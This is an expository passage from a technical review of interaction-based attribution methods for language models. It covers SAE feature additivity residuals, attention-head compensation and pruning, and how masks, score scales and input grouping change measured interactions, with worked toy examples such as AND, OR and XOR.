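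Another important pair was "class" and "ify", two pieces of one word. Interactions within words were weak in BERT, but that study used a different model and measure. AttnLRP values are also not scores on masked prompts, so these pairs need not match Gemma's Harsanyi interactions. Baniecki and colleagues checked whether their method recovered the two to four pairs per prompt that people had labeled as interacting. They describe the language experiments as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would also need tests of faithfulness, such as inserting and deleting the token pairs.

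## Whether the effects of internal features and attention heads add up

To study how a network computes its output, researchers often switch off parts of the network instead of hiding parts of the prompt. The same mathematics applies, with internal parts as the variables and v(S) as the score when only the parts in S are active. A first-order explanation is accurate if the effects of the parts add up.

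The parts are usually attention heads or features. Attention heads move information between tokens. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that represents each activation of the network as a sum of a few directions, ideally with each direction corresponding to one recognizable concept.

### Removing features from one activation

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of features add up. For each prompt, they took the activation h at one layer and one token position and selected the 16 most active features. They then removed some of these features and let the remaining layers run as usual:

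h(S) = h − Σ over all selected features i outside S of zᵢ · dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the original activation.

The score was usually the difference between two logits, which are the raw values a model assigns to possible next tokens. For subject–verb agreement, it was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Other tasks included copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing two numbers. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

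The features' contributions to the activation add up by construction. Ma and colleagues prove that the features' effects on the score also add up if the remaining layers compute an affine function of the tested activations (a constant plus a weighted sum of their entries). Any measured interaction must therefore come from nonlinear computation in those layers.

### The additivity residual

Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of order r, is the share of the score's variance that the best approximation of order r leaves unexplained, or 1 − R². In the three-word example, SAR is 0.79 at order one and 0.05 at order two.

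Their first theorem expresses this residual through interactions. If each feature stays in with probability p, independently of the others, then

SAR_r = (1/V) · Σ over all B with |B| > r of [p(1 − p)]^|B| · Δ̄(B)²,

where V is the variance of the score and Δ̄(B) is the interaction of the features in B, averaged over random choices of the other features. The main experiments use p = ½, so each pair contributes a sixteenth of its squared average interaction. For "never" and "fails", whose interaction averages 5.5, the contribution is 5.5²/16 = 1.89, the square of their Fourier coefficient.

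The second theorem concerns ranking, because people who combine features often care more about which combination has the largest effect than about exact scores. If an approximation ranks two states in the wrong order, its error in the difference between them is at least as large as the true difference. Squaring both quantities and averaging over all pairs of states shows that the misranked pairs account for at most SAR_r of the total squared difference between states. In the three-word example, the best first-order fit misranks 8 of the 28 pairs. These 8 pairs account for 20 percent of the total squared difference, well below the limit of 79 percent.

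### Small residuals in late layers

Ma and colleagues measured SAR in 57 combinations of model, layer and task. They used three main models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and four smaller ones. For each prompt they sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible states, fitted the approximations to 256 of them and tested on the other 128.

The median first-order residual was positive in all 57 cases. Control tests with an affine score gave essentially zero, so the estimation method did not create the residuals. A nonlinear network should have some interactions, so their size is more informative than their existence. In each large model, the study made its main comparisons at a layer between about two thirds and three quarters of the way through. The median residual at these layers ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single features explained roughly 92 to 98 percent of the variance. For comparison,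 single words explained 84 percent in short film reviews, and single sentences explained 38 percent in short HotpotQA prompts.

The effects of features in late layers may look so additive partly because few layers follow. For name copying in GPT-2 Small, the residual fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. In the three main models, it fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

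The size of the intervention also matters, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of the nine settings they tested. A first-order explanation that works for small changes to an activation may fail for larger ones.

### Features compared with random mixtures

To test whether the features themselves make a difference, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same set of activations and have the same sum, so the results differ from before only when some but not all of them are kept.

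The features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of the three main models and six tasks. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) but almost zero when the same model compared numbers (0.065 against 0.066). This suggests that autoencoder features are usually better units for a simple explanation than arbitrary directions.

However, the mixtures may have been at a disadvantage. When we keep half of the features, each one is either absent or at its original strength, but when we keep half of the mixtures, the rotation leaves about a third of the features with either a negative strength or more than their original strength. The later layers rarely process such activations in normal use, and this alone could produce additional interactions.

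An autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately does not necessarily have features whose effects are more additive. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the first-order fit wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the score. SAR had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the rate of these mistakes, although some correlation is expected because both measures come from the same fit.

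### What pairs add

Adding a term for every pair improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on new states (rank fidelity) rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The researchers also used each fit to choose the state with the highest score. The first-order fit's choice fell short of the true best by 2.7 percent of the range of scores, and the second-order fit's choice fell short by 0.5 percent.

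The second-order fit has 137 coefficients and the first-order fit has only 17, so the improvement could have come simply from having more coefficients. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairs gave better rankings than the triples in all 18 combinations.

Adding pairwise terms typically explained 60 to 90 percent of what the first-order fit missed, but only 28 percent when Gemma compared numbers. These figures are probably too low because the regression fitted 137 coefficients to 256 observations. Its squared error on new data is therefore roughly twice that of the best possible second-order fit, so much of the remaining error comes from the small sample and not from triples.

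### Why steering is less additive

We can also steer a model by adding feature directions to its activations. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The score was the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Approximation | Variance explained | Rank fidelity | Squared difference in misranked pairs |
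|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 36% | 0.5874 | 14.4% |
| Second order | 61% | 0.7790 | 6.1% |

The individual effects were much less additive than in the removal experiments. The number of directions does not explain this, because the first-order residual was already 0.26 with only six directions, while removing six active features from Gemma-3 1B gave residuals between 0.02 and 0.06.

One likely cause is that the directions are added at 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. A direction added at layer 12 changes the computation in every later layer, including those where the other directions are added. In the removal experiments, by contrast, all changes occurred at the same point. Adding directions can also push activations further from their usual range than removing features does.

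Scoring by accuracy instead of logits may matter just as much. A model's answer changes only when a different option gets the highest logit. Suppose the correct option trails the leading one by 1 point, and two steering directions each raise its logit by 0.6. Their effects on the logit add up, but neither direction alone changes the answer, while using both makes it correct. The directions therefore interact in their effect on accuracy even though they don't interact in their effect on the logit. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out some of these jumps, but not all. Scoring the same combinations by logits would show how much of the residual comes from this effect.

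SAR is also relative to the variance of the score, so a high residual does not mean that the interactions had large practical effects. If the combinations hardly changed the model's overall accuracy, a few questions with unpredictable answers could account for most of the variance.

Results varied across individual subjects, each tested with 100 questions. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity in chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law it raised the unexplained share of the variance from 77 to 93 percent. The best second-order fit cannot be worse than the best first-order fit, so the 512 combinations used for fitting were not enough to estimate the pair terms in law reliably.

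### Heads that compensate for one another

The usual way to measure an attention head's importance is to remove it and see how much the score drops. This can greatly underestimate the head's importance if other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

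*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined such a case in the indirect-object task, where a few "name mover" heads copy the correct name into the output. When researchers removed three of these heads, later heads compensated in two ways. Backup heads attended more to the name and copied it themselves. Other heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict, lowered it less.

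In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit dropped when they removed the head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up for the other 0.3.

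We can describe this example with Harsanyi interactions if a single backup head does all the compensating. Suppose the main head contributes 0.5, and the backup contributes 0.3 only when the main head is missing. The score is 0.5 with both heads, 0.5 with the main head alone, 0.3 with the backup alone and 0 with neither, so the pair has an interaction of −0.3. Removing the main head lowers the score by 0.2 and removing the backup doesn't change it, yet removing both lowers it by 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.35 for the main head and 0.15 for the backup, which at least show that the backup has a role.

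Rushing and Nanda found compensation for removed attention heads in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

A negative interaction also doesn't prove that two heads do the same job. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of the compensation to the final layer normalization, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the activation, removing the head shrinks the activation. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. This happens even after the last layer, where no other head could take over.

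*Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed Harsanyi interactions between groups of attention heads directly. It divided the heads in each layer of a Llama model and several Qwen models into eight groups, which gives 256 combinations per layer, and used the log odds of the correct answer as the score. To mask a group, it made the group's heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Few of the interactions were large and positive, most were close to zero, and some were negative.

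Qu and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as competition between heads, but backup heads and normalization would also produce negative interactions, even if no head worked against another. The researchers also used the interactions to adjust the models, reducing unusually strong attention to single tokens in all heads except those with the largest positive interaction. Average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. The interactions are therefore useful for choosing which heads to adjust, but the improvement does not show that competition was the original problem.

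### Pruning attention heads

If heads can replace one another, ranking them individually is a poor way to choose which group to remove. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to prune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and test whether accounting for interactions helps. Working on three layers (96 heads) at a time, they measured the model's accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of these heads on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They fitted one surrogate with interactions and one without to these results, then used each to choose which heads to keep.

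On the 111 remaining questions, the heads chosen with interactions gave higher accuracy than both those chosen by the linear surrogate and the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. This held for early, middle and late layers and at every level of pruning tested. With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any one comparison.

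Interactions also accounted for a larger share of the surrogate's variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for features, whose residuals usually fell with depth. The experiments are too different for these results to contradict each other, since Butler and colleagues removed heads across three layers and measured accuracy instead of logits.

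Their masking procedure also creates some interactions within layers. When they removed heads, they scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. If 16 of 32 heads remain, each counts double, and if 8 remain, each counts four times as much. The effect of one head then depends on how many others are present, even if their original contributions add up. The researchers used this rescaling at every depth, so it does not by itself explain why the share of interactions increased.

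### Are triples of heads small enough to ignore?

The ranking of GPT-2's heads that omits interactions above order two comes from *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026). Its value function is the joint entropy of the heads, rather than the model's score. This entropy measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are over 500 math problems, based on which tokens receive the most attention.

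In GPT-2's first layer, the pairs had values between about 5.4 and 6.2. All the triples that Bouchaffra calculated were negative, and one was −5.4. Taken at face value, this undermines the ranking, because a triple as large in magnitude as a pair is too large to ignore.

However, the sample was probably too small to measure either pairs or triples. With 500 examples, the estimated entropy cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.215, and it reaches this limit when no pattern occurs twice. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT had a value of 6.215, but two unrelated heads would have the same value if neither repeated a pattern. Similarly, if one head in the GPT-2 triple had an entropy of 5.4, and the other heads and all the combinations were at the limit, the formula would give exactly −5.4, whether or not the heads had anything in common.

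The ranking also gives overlap between heads the wrong sign. When the patterns of two heads overlap, their joint entropy is lower than the sum of their separate entropies, so their Harsanyi interaction is negative. Bouchaffra's formula instead adds half of the overlap to each head's importance, which favors heads that duplicate others.

Pruning by this ranking still worked better than random pruning when many heads were removed. Removing 20 percent of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Below about 12 percent, random removal sometimes did better. Bouchaffra did not compare this ranking with one based on single heads, so the experiment does not show whether the pair terms helped.

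### Removing interactions from activations

All of these experiments remove parts of the network and infer the interactions from the scores. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, instead removed the interactions themselves. They gave language models prompts that say a conference lasts from January 13 to March 13, then begin to say that this equals the time between May 13 and another date, which the model has to supply. The correct next word is "July". If we number the months and call the three in the prompt A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), wrapping around after December.

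The researchers ran the model on prompts with every combination of three months and recorded the activation at the last token in each layer. They then split each activation into an average over all prompts, a term for each single month, a term for each pair and a term for all three. This resembles the calculation of Harsanyi interactions, but it compares different months instead of present and masked months, and each term is a vector instead of a number.

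If we know any two of the months, all twelve answers are still equally likely, just as knowing two of three bits doesn't help predict their XOR. The answer can therefore appear only in the three-month interaction term, and an explanation that includes only single months and pairs would miss it completely.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing the A–B term around layers 15 to 17 sharply lowered accuracy. From about layer 18, the three-month term became essential instead. Keeping only this term and the average in the activation made the model more accurate than when it was intact, apparently because the other terms had interfered with the answer. Arora and colleagues found the same sequence in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and also for weekdays, hours and musical notes.

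The B–C and C–A terms also reflected the differences between their months in a regular way, but unlike the A–B term, they could be removed with barely any effect on accuracy. An interaction can therefore be clearly present in a network's activations without contributing to its answer, so researchers have to remove it to find out whether it matters.

In another test, Arora and colleagues removed the A–B term at layer 15 and let the model continue. The three-month term then did not develop at layer 18 and stayed much weaker than usual in later layers. The model seems to compute the interval between the first two months before adding it to the third. The answer is a third-order interaction among the months in the prompt, but only a second-order interaction between that interval and the third month.

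## How the choice of mask, score and input unit changes the interactions

As the date task illustrates, the order of an interaction depends on what we count as a variable. The interactions also depend on the score and the mask, because we calculate them from the value function v, which depends on the experimenter's choices as well as the network. Two researchers can therefore correctly find different interactions in the same network on the same input.

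### Log odds, probabilities and decisions

Suppose the log odds of an answer are 0 when two words are both masked, and each word adds 2 whether or not the other is present.

| Words kept | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| first | 2 | 0.881 |
| second | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 |

Suppose the log odds of a class are 0 with two words masked, 2 with either word present and 4 with both. In log odds, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In probability, it is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28. The second word raises the probability by 38 percentage points alone but by only 10 after the first, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Treating the negative interaction as a sign of redundancy would lead to the wrong conclusion that the words provide overlapping evidence.

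The sign also depends on the starting log odds. If they start at −4 instead of 0, the interaction in probability is +0.28, and if they start at −2, it is zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the sign depends on the threshold. If the log odds start at 0 and the threshold for yes is 1, either word is enough and the interaction is −1. If the threshold is 3, both words are necessary and the interaction is +1.

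Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived Shapley values for logistic and probit regression, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. They used two independent, normally distributed features and masked a feature by averaging over its possible values. Each feature's Shapley value for the weighted sum depended only on that feature, but its Shapley value for the probability also depended on the other feature and on how widely both varied.

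In a probit model with an intercept of 1 and two features with standard deviations of 2 and 1, an input where both features equal their averages has Shapley values of zero for the weighted sum. For the probability, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give 0.135 and 0.048, because ruling out unusually low values of a feature raises the predicted probability. They also found that the sign of a Shapley value and the most important feature can differ between the two scales.

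Rescaling cannot remove every interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some increasing transformation of the scale can remove an interaction if the lines in a plot of the effects do not cross. In the three-word example, "fails" lowers the score by 2 on its own but raises it by 2 after "never". No increasing transformation can turn a decrease into an increase, so the two words interact on every scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes whose effect reverses between environments. By contrast, "impress" raises the score with or without "fails", and "fails" lowers it with or without "impress", so a suitable scale would make their interaction zero.

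The choice of scale also matters for other attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of the score as the input changes gradually from blank to complete. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used this method to explain the logit, the log probability and the probability of the same generated token. The resulting rankings of prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because on the same model the sum of the attributions differed from the total change in the logit by a median of 47 percent, even with 200 steps.

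Log odds are a reasonable default because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends them for measurements between 0 and 1, and suggests reporting at least two scales when the right one is unclear. However, log odds magnify tiny differences near 0 and 1, so a large interaction can have almost no effect on the answer. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, since revised with 2026 models), Mohammadi added blank lines to a question about two flights. Gemma 4 31B's score varied by 5.19 in log odds, but its probability of choosing the cheaper flight never rose above one in a thousand.

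### What takes the place of a masked word

The table shows five ways to mask "never" in "never fails to impress".

| Method | What the model receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "fails to impress" | The remaining words can form a new sentence with a different meaning |
| Mask token | a special symbol, then "fails to impress" | The model may never have learned what the symbol means |
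| Baseline embedding | a fixed vector, then "fails to impress" | The vector may not correspond to any word |
| Resampling | a random word from other texts, then "fails to impress" | Many combinations never occur in real text |
| Conditional averaging | words that fit the gap, such as "often" or "never" | The likely words can restore the masked information |

A substitute that looks neutral can still change the score. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the question about flights, the model Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Since even invisible text can have this effect, a row of underscores can hardly be treated as the absence of input.

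Masking can also push predictions consistently toward one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their example, an image classifier correctly detected a tumor in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumor was still visible.

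This bias can create interactions unrelated to the image. Suppose the score drops by 1 whenever fewer than five of ten patches are visible, and the patches have no other effect. Each of the 252 groups of five patches then has an interaction of +1, and the full set of ten has an interaction of −126.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a linear function of the model's class scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the intact ones. This improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans. But a single linear correction to the log odds of a two-class model multiplies all interactions by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. They got better results with a separate correction for each fraction of variables masked, which could remove the one-point drop in the example. A remaining weakness is that the correction is fitted to reproduce the original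 prediction even when the mask hides the tumor.

### Whether to break correlations

Resampling fills in the masked variables without using the visible ones, which breaks the correlations between them, while conditional averaging preserves these correlations. The difference matters even for a model that only adds two numbers. Suppose the two numbers are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both equal 1 on the input we want to explain.

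With resampling, each number contributes 1 and there is no interaction. With conditional averaging, if one number is 1, the expected value of the other is 0.8. The score is therefore 1.8 with either number alone and 2 with both, which gives an interaction of −1.6. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls such interactions redundant and distinguishes them from synergistic ones. Both methods give each number a Shapley value of 1, so the Shapley values don't show this difference.

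*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) defends keeping the correlations. If each of two variables exactly determines the other, they receive the same importance, even if the formula for the function mentions only one. The paper considers this reasonable because we could write the function in terms of either variable. The argument concerns importance across a whole dataset, and it is less convincing for a network, which may read one variable and ignore the other. Nguyen cites a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues whose title sums up the choice: *True to the model or true to the data?*

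It makes sense to break the correlations between parts of the input when studying which combinations a network uses, although the network then has to process inputs that would never occur. If the question is instead which parts of the input carry information about the output, it makes sense to keep the correlations.

### Baselines chosen for sparsity

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that how a baseline value looks is a poor guide to how well it represents a missing input. Blurring a bird's forehead leaves some information about the forehead in the image, while several black squares can form a line that the network reacts to. They propose choosing the baseline values that leave the fewest salient interactions.

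Ren and colleagues use the function (x − 2)(y − 3) with the input x = 3, y = 4 as an example. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the function zero, so the only interaction is 1 for the pair. Baselines of 1 and 1 give a constant of 2, effects of −4 and −3 for the single variables, and an interaction of 6 for the pair. The Shapley values change from 0.5 and 0.5 to −1 and 0. Both sets of interactions reproduce their scores exactly, but Ren and colleagues prefer the first because it is simpler. In this case the first is also easier to approximate, since the best first-order fit explains 67 percent of the variance, compared with 10 percent for the second.

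The learned baselines were tested on 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. Parts of each image were randomly masked, and the remaining interaction strength was measured relative to the original image, after subtracting the amount found in white noise.

| Masking method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
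| Conditional averaging | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baselines did best, but they were designed to reduce something close to this measure. Sparsity alone cannot identify a good mask. For a single input, the sparsest baseline is the input itself, because masking then changes nothing and all interactions are zero. Fitting shared baselines to many inputs avoids this case, but baselines close to typical inputs may still have an advantage.

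The training procedure also suppresses low-order interactions by design. Ren and colleagues prove that wrong baselines can split one high-order interaction into many low-order ones, so in practice their procedure penalizes only low-order effects. Baselines chosen this way are therefore unsuitable for testing whether low-order interactions dominate.

Fitting the interactions can make them sparser even when the mask is fixed. Chen and colleagues found that their fitted AND and OR interactions were sparser than plain Harsanyi interactions, even after they counted each Harsanyi interaction twice to make the lists equally long. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of fit, so their averages of 10 to 79 salient interactions are partly a result of the fitting.

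The method cannot fully explain the sparsity, however, because random scores would compress far less well than the networks' scores did. To show how much sparsity the method adds, a study would also have to report the plain Harsanyi interactions under an ordinary mask.

### Masked states the model was trained on

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs set two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of interventions on the model to within a stated tolerance, and those interventions, such as masking a word, must produce states that the model was trained to handle. Otherwise, in their view, the output shows how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input rather than what the missing word contributed.

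*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that mask tokens remove a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. This can be true only if the model has learned to treat the token as a missing word. Most language models are trained to predict the next token from complete text, which doesn't teach them to treat any symbol that way. BERT did learn to fill in masked words, but its training masked only about 15 percent of each text, while many experiments mask half.

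Guide Labs trained its model Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts in which each token had been masked with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1, so the training data included both lightly and almost completely masked texts. Madsen and colleagues measure a token's importance by masking it and recording how much the output's logit falls. This fall is the token's removed-last effect.

A mask that the model saw in training can still affect the interactions. A model trained to reconstruct missing words infers them from the visible ones. If it did this perfectly, its probabilities would be averages over all the words that could fill the gaps, weighted by how likely they are given the visible words. Masking would then work like conditional averaging, so correlated words could interact even if the model only adds up their effects.

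Applying the training condition strictly would exclude most measurements on Qwen and Llama models. That seems too severe, because a surrogate with a high R² correctly predicts how such a model responds to masked prompts. It is still unclear whether those responses reflect how the model processes ordinary text.

### Merging words into phrases and sentences

When we merge variables into larger blocks, the interaction between a set of blocks is the sum of the original interactions I(T) over every group T of variables that come only from those blocks, with at least one from each. An interaction whose variables are all in one block becomes part of that block's own effect.

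If we merge "never" and "fails" into one phrase, its effect is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. The effect of "impress" is still 2, and its interaction with the phrase is −2 − 1 + 3 = 0. A first-order explanation is now exact, whereas the best first-order explanation for the separate words explained only 21 percent of the variance. If we instead merge "fails" and "impress", the phrase has an effect of −1 and its interaction with "never" is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5. The best first-order explanation then explains 42 percent of the variance.

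Merging words into blocks never raises the highest interaction order, because a group of three words can belong to at most three blocks. But it can make individual interactions larger, and it hides the effects of words within a block. For example, the block "never fails" has an effect of 1, but we can't tell from this number that deleting "never" alone would reverse the meaning.

The Shapley value of a phrase also differs from the sum of its words' values. "Never fails" has a value of 1 as a phrase, but the values of its two words add up to 1.5. This is because the two words together receive two thirds of the three-word interaction when they are treated separately, but half when they are treated as one phrase.

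Mohammadi measured how much grouping matters on longer prompts. The prompts asked Qwen 3.8 27B to choose between two flights with given prices and travel times. Mohammadi calculated Shapley values for all parts of the prompt and added up their absolute values. The share belonging to the two prices and two travel times depended on the grouping:

| Grouping | Number of variables | Median share of prices and times |
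|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| Four values, all other text as one variable | 5 | 64.7% |

The phrases have a larger share partly because they include the words around each value. Putting all the other text into one variable lets its positive and negative effects cancel and changes how interactions are divided. Replacing the underscores with random tokens or removing them, or using probabilities instead of log odds, left the median share between 16.4 and 24.6 percent. The share therefore depended much more on the grouping than on the mask or the scale, although individual interactions may have changed more than the share did.

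### Random and long answers

Many applications sample each token of an answer from the model's probabilities, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers and different scores. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied this in *llmSHAP* by having GPT-4.1 mini name a disease from a list of symptoms. They masked symptoms and scored each new answer by comparing its numerical representation with that of the answer for the full list.

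Shapley values normally add up to the full effect, a property called efficiency, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once for every order in which the input units can be added. If the model generates a new answer each time, these scores no longer cancel exactly and efficiency fails. Storing one answer per masked prompt and reusing it restores efficiency, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this makes the model look less random than it is. They also consider averaging several answers, which reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if each calculation draws new ones. Storing the average for each masked prompt would both reduce the noise and restore efficiency.

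The interactions are still noisy after restoring efficiency. If each stored similarity has random noise of 0.05, an interaction among ten symptoms has noise of 1.6. That is larger than the difference in score between an identical answer (1) and an unrelated one (about 0).

If the model's token probabilities are available, researchers can instead measure how likely the original answer is after masking parts of the input, as ContextCite and SPEX do. But this measures support for only one wording of the answer.

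For long answers, one must also decide whether to count the model's own earlier words as input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". Nguyen therefore proposes that every attribution specify the score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, how the model generates it, and which inputs can receive credit. Known impossibility results for attribution methods assume that one has already decided which inputs to count.

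In a test on 120 factual questions, 29 percent of the attribution went to the model's own earlier words, 25 percent to the question, and the rest to system instructions and formatting. The question also had an indirect effect, because the earlier words depended on it. When Nguyen kept those words fixed and divided the credit only among the prompt tokens, about two of the top five tokens changed on average.

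Which text stays visible during masking also affects Harsanyi interactions. If "Le chien est" stays visible in every masked state, its interaction with "black" counts as an effect of "black" alone. If a model writes out its reasoning, keeping that reasoning fixed can make the prompt look unimportant, because the reasoning already contains the relevant facts. Generating new reasoning for each masked prompt includes the prompt's influence through the reasoning, but adds randomness.

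We also lose detail when we explain a whole answer at once. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so each interaction for the answer is the sum of the corresponding interactions for its tokens. Two words in the prompt can interact positively for one token of the answer and negatively for another, and the total may be zero.

### Three effects side by side

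A simple way to look for interactions in any set-up is to compare three numbers that Mohammadi lists for each part of a prompt: its effect alone, its removed-last effect and its Shapley value. The three are equal if there are no interactions, and the Shapley value is the midpoint of the other two if no interaction exceeds order two.

The table applies this to Muse Glimmer's choice between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Positive numbers favor the cheaper flight, option A. Mohammadi masked words with underscores in one experiment and made small edits to the complete question in the other. The midpoints are calculated from the published effects.

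| Part of the prompt | Alone | Removed last | Midpoint | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: put both options on one line | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Edit: replace "Flight" with "Option" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Word: "$200" | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Word: "2 hours" | 0.06 | −2.31 | −1.13 | −0.37 |
| Word: "B." in the answer instruction | −4.94 | −2.00 | −3.47 | −1.30 |

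All five rows show interactions. For the two edits, the midpoint differs from the Shapley value by no more than the rounding in the model's scores, so a second-order explanation might be enough. For the words, the differences are many times the sampling error, so there must be interactions of order three or higher. An explanation based only on single words and pairs would miss them.

Both experiments use the same model and question, but in one, every combination of edits is a complete question, while in the other, most of the masked prompts contain many underscores. A price means little when most of the words around it are missing, which is why "$200" has a small Shapley value even though removing it from the complete prompt changes the score by 1.88. The experiments also use different variables, so they do not isolate the effect of the mask.

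Computing the alone and removed-last effects for the 49 parts of this prompt takes 100 runs, compared with up to 50,000 for Mohammadi's estimates of the Shapley values. A clear difference between a part's two effects proves that there are interactions, but the effects can also agree when there are interactions, as they did for the word "impress".

A word's average effect can also be near zero when its effects in different contexts vary widely. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 price in 1,024 versions of the question. The word raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. Its average effect was −0.01 in log odds, but adding it to the original wording changed the model's choice.

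## Cases with known answers where attributions succeed or mislead

An explanation can predict the model's score on every masked input and still not answer the user's question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, while a regulator may ask which facts were enough to justify it. Neither question is about hiding parts of the input. Researchers can test whether attributions answer such questions on functions small enough to work out the right answers by hand.

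### AND, OR and XOR

The table covers functions of two variables that can each be 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both variables are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. The table also includes the average of the two variables, which has no interaction. We explain the input where both variables are 1 and mask a variable by setting it to 0.

| Function | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Effect of each alone | Interaction of the pair | Shapley value of each |
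|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

AND, OR and the average have the same Shapley values, but masking one variable of the full input lowers the output by 1 for AND, 1/2 for the average and 0 for OR. For XOR, both Shapley values are zero, as they would be for a model that ignores its input, yet masking either variable changes the output from 0 to 1. XOR is the two-variable case of parity, and the best first-order fit explains none of its variance, compared with two thirds for AND and OR. The pairwise interaction differs for each of the four functions, so a second-order explanation tells them apart.

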